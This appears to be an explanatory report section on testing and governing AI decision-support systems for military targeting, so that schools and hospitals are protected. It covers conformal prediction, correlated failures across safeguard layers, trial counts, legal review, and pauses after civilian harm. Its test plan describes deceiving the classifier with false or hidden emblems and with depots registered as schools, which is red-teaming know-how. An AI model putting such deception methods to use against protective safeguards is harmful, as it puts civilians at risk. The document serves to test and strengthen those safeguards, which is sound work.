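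The test was easier than wartime use would be. The team had removed images in which the school was indistinguishable from the buildings around it, which might exclude a school in a former barracks. The training and test images were also taken in the same countries at about the same time.

On the test images, the best model found 99.7% of the schools. When the team ran the system across all of Senegal, its predictions matched 6,983 of the 9,033 schools in the official data, or 77%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the national comparison used a stricter confidence threshold and some of the official coordinates were wrong. But an army that used such a model to protect schools would face the same bad coordinates. The system also predicted 5,369 schools that matched no official record. Some are probably real schools that belong on a list, and others are false alarms.

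#### Predicting where a model will do badly

A command may have no labelled images from the country where it is about to fight. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate a model's loss of accuracy in a new country without such images. They trained a model on each of 25 countries in the Functional Map of the World dataset, tested it in the others, and compared the loss with several measures of distance between countries. The measure that tracked the loss most closely needed only the coordinates of the sites. A pretrained model turned each pair of coordinates into a description of what such a place tends to be like, and an algorithm calculated how much one country's descriptions would have to change to match another's.

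This distance had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the loss of accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it predicted the loss better than distance in kilometres did. That correlation is too weak to certify a system for a new country, but it can help testers choose which countries to hold out.

### Recognising that a case is unfamiliar

A model would do less harm in new conditions if it could detect them and pass the case to a person. Methods that let a classifier answer "unknown" are meant to do this, but satellite images of buildings are a hard case for them. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) treated 31 of the 62 categories as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Given one image of each kind, the nine methods they tested picked out the unfamiliar one 51% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give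 50%. On an easier, widely used test with everyday photographs, the same methods scored 90% to 95%. All nine used CLIP with few or no training images, so a model fully trained on satellite images might do better.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The model returns a set of possible labels, and a statistical guarantee limits how often the right one is missing. To protect hospitals, engineers could apply it as follows:

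1. Collect images of *n* hospitals that the model did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to "hospital". A high score means that the model nearly overlooked the hospital.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score at position *(n + 1) × (1 − α)*, rounded up.
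4. Keep "hospital" as a possible label for any new building whose score is no higher than that.

With 199 hospitals and a miss rate of 5%, the position is 200 × 0.95, or 190. If the 190th score is 0.88, the software keeps "hospital" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 12%. A building that the model rates 47% barracks and 29% hospital would therefore go back to staff.

If the new hospital comes from the same population as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all of them are ranked. The software misses it only if its score falls in the last ten places, so the chance of a miss is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will return many more buildings that are not hospitals.

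Engineers should calibrate each protected category separately, because the ordinary version of the method has a guarantee that holds only on average over all buildings. If 2% of buildings are hospitals, a model could miss every hospital and still keep the right label for 98% of buildings.

#### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument fails once new hospitals stop resembling the calibration hospitals. Say that 30% of a city's clinics are now in old barracks, and that the model gives each of these a 1% probability of being a hospital. All of them fall below the threshold, so the miss rate for the whole city becomes:

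*0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%*

The software would still report a miss rate of 5%, because it calculated that figure from the old hospitals.

A change only in how often each category appears leaves the guarantee intact if engineers have calibrated the system separately for hospitals, because each hospital still looks like the ones in the calibration data. If hospitals in a new region look different, the guarantee fails, but engineers can restore it with a few hundred labelled images from that region.

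A change of meaning is worse because correcting for it leaves the guarantee nearly useless. Engineers can make the guarantee valid again by adding converted clinics to the calibration data, but the threshold then has to fall so far that the software returns almost every barracks. Adding data doesn't fix deception, because the enemy chooses cases that the calibration data lack.

### Three layers and one shared fault

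Designers often answer the weaknesses of one safeguard by adding others. Say that the model wrongly proposes 5% of protected places as targets, the rule layer misses 2% and the human reviewer misses 10%. If these errors are independent, the chance that a protected place gets past all three is:

*0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000*

Now suppose that 1% of cases share a fault that defeats all three layers. For example, the model may have learned from an old record that also supplies the rule layer and the reviewer's file. The chance becomes:

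*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 100*

With 10,000 protected places, that is about 101 misses instead of one. Halving the share of cases with the common fault would cut the total almost in half, while halving the miss rate of every layer would barely change it.

Even a partial overlap in the layers' failures matters, because dust, darkness or haste can make the same cases hard for all of them. Suppose that in the hardest 10% of cases the three miss rates are 30%, 10% and 40%, while the averages over all cases stay at 5%, 2% and 10%. The hard cases alone add 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.0012, to the combined miss rate. About 1 protected place in 800 is then missed by all three layers, 12 times as many as multiplying the averages predicts.

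Testing the three layers separately could not distinguish these examples, because the averages would be the same in all of them. Only a test that sends the same case through every layer can reveal a shared fault.

### A test plan

The whole system should go through the test, including its databases and the people who approve targets. A reasonable plan has these steps:

1. **Hold out later years and whole regions.** Before training starts, engineers set aside all images from the most recent years and from several countries. Some test cases should be new in both respects, because the regional gap in *WILDS* appeared only when the years changed as well.
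2. **Plant stale records.** Testers find real sites that have changed use, restore the old entries in a copy of the database, and put the sites into the normal queue. They should also move some coordinates. Tingzon and colleagues found many schools whose recorded position was several hundred metres from the building, well beyond a margin of 18 metres.
3. **Cut the data links.** Testers disconnect the no-strike list, supply an expired one, block the satellite positioning signal and crash the rule layer halfway through a check. The system should return the proposal every time.
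4. **Hire people to deceive it.** A separate team paints false emblems, hides real ones and registers depots as schools. Its members should know how the system works, because an enemy may find out.
5. **Count misses and false alarms separately.** The results need a separate line for each protected category, region and type of change.

Reviewers must not know which cases are planted. They should see protected places mixed in with lawful targets, at the pace they would face in a war. If they see only the dangerous cases that got past the software, they will soon learn to reject everything.

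The choice of accuracy measure can change which test conditions look worst. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) compared a crop-mapping model with four sets of reference maps. The model's overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 40.2% as the maps got further from the American region where it had trained. When every crop was given equal weight, the model scored lowest on the Canadian maps, where its overall accuracy was middling. Hospitals are rare compared with houses, so a targeting system can improve its overall accuracy while missing more hospitals.

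#### How many trials

If a system misses a share *p* of protected places, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is *(1 − p)^n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% for *p* = 0.001:

*0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

About 3,000 trials without a miss are therefore enough. If the system misses once, the testers need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and if it misses twice, they need about 6,300. They should set the number of trials beforehand, because testers who continue until the results look good will approve too many bad systems.

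The trials have to be independent. Suppose a test uses 100 pictures of each of 30 hospitals. If the model succeeds or fails on all the pictures of a hospital together, the 3,000 pictures amount to only 30 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

Results from one kind of change also don't apply to another, so testing all four to the same standard takes about 12,000 trials. At 14.4 minutes of human review each, that is 2,880 hours, or 12 days for 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts. This is a modest amount of work for a system that may propose thousands of targets. Finding 3,000 buildings that have actually changed use is probably harder than finding the reviewers' time.

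Directly confirming the 1 in 10,000 miss rate from the three-layer example would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. Anyone who claims a rate that low after a smaller test is assuming that the layers fail independently.

### Who approves the system, and when they must do it again

Under Article 36 of Protocol I, a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare, but a state can avoid the dispute by reviewing the software anyway.

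A legal review depends on test results. A lawyer who has seen results only from daylight tests in a desert has no basis for approving the system's use in a city at night, and should state in the approval that it doesn't cover such use.

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and further testing when the system changes, including through machine learning. Unless an exception applies, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

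The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that selects and engages targets by itself. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that this definition is broad enough to include some missile defences and even landmines. The definition still excludes software like Maven because an officer selects each target, even though Maven helped to strike thousands of them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

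The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would close part of this gap by requiring the Pentagon to apply its AI policy to software that helps staff develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks (Brian Hudson, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026).

Approval should apply to one version of a system under stated conditions. A command should have to seek it again when:

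- the developer retrains or replaces the model
- forces take the system to a new region or connect a new sensor
- a database that several layers rely on changes
- the system misses a protected place in use

Lundgren and Wood argue that systems that keep learning while in use almost certainly cannot go through the testing that weapons require. Designers can avoid this problem by freezing the model during operations and treating each update as a new version.

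#### Limits set by the developer

A company can also restrict what a military does with its model. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be given that label. Anthropic sued, and the Pentagon kept using Claude while it began a six-month phase-out.

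The dispute shows that a developer can refuse and a large customer can then look for another supplier. Neither limit would have protected a school from a decision support system, because a weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer approves each target. A contract that required a no-strike check or regular tests under changed conditions would be more useful for protecting schools. The developer would still need a way to verify compliance, which is difficult on a classified network.

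### A pause after grave harm

Congress has started to look at what happens after approval. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, list questions for members to ask defence officials about AI targeting and its safeguards. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. Senators have proposed restrictions, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in what Congress has done so far.

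Hudson proposes requiring the military to stop using a system for similar missions for a time if credible evidence shows that a strike involving it gravely harmed civilians. Independent investigators would examine the data and how officers approved the strike, and the military would have to tell the public what part the system played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit. The Red Cross has also recommended that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

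Statistics can help set the trigger for a review. If the approved miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is correct, a system has about a 5% chance of any miss in its first 50 proposals that involve protected places. One miss that early is a strong sign that the approved rate was wrong. After 5,000 such proposals, a command should expect about five misses, so one more is weak evidence of a new fault. That miss may still have killed a hundred people, which is a good reason to let the scale of the harm trigger a review too.

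#### The military case against it

A commander has serious reasons to oppose such a rule. The enemy would keep fighting while the software was off. If 20 soldiers with Maven now do work that once took 2,000 people, switching it off leaves a command without the staff to replace it. If the command stopped attacking, missile launchers it would have destroyed might kill its own troops or civilians on its side. If it tried to process the same number of targets with slower tools and tired people, it might harm more civilians than it did with the software.

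An enemy could also use the rule to get its opponent's best system suspended, by moving families into a headquarters or faking evidence of a massacre. A public account of the failure might reveal how to deceive the system. And the suspension might not fix the cause. If an old database entry led to the strike on the school in Minab, suspending Maven alone would have left that entry in place.

These arguments are strong against switching off a whole system across a war, but Hudson proposes suspending it only for comparable missions. After Minab, the suspension could have covered planned strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody had recently checked, while air defence, support for troops under fire and attacks on moving launchers continued. Since 50 analysts can re-check 300 such sites in about 12 hours, a first pause might last days rather than months. The suspension should also cover any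 database that the first evidence implicates.

A command needs a way to work without Maven because a cyberattack or a broken data link could disable it as suddenly as a pause would. This weakens the argument that a shortage of staff makes a pause impractical. The risk of manipulation is harder to remove. Investigators outside the targeting team could judge the evidence quickly, but they will sometimes be wrong, and keeping the pause short limits what the enemy gains from their mistakes.

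Armed forces already accept this kind of interruption for other equipment. In December 2023 the US military grounded all its V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen. However, that grounding came in peacetime, when it was less disruptive, and it followed the deaths of the military's own personnel.
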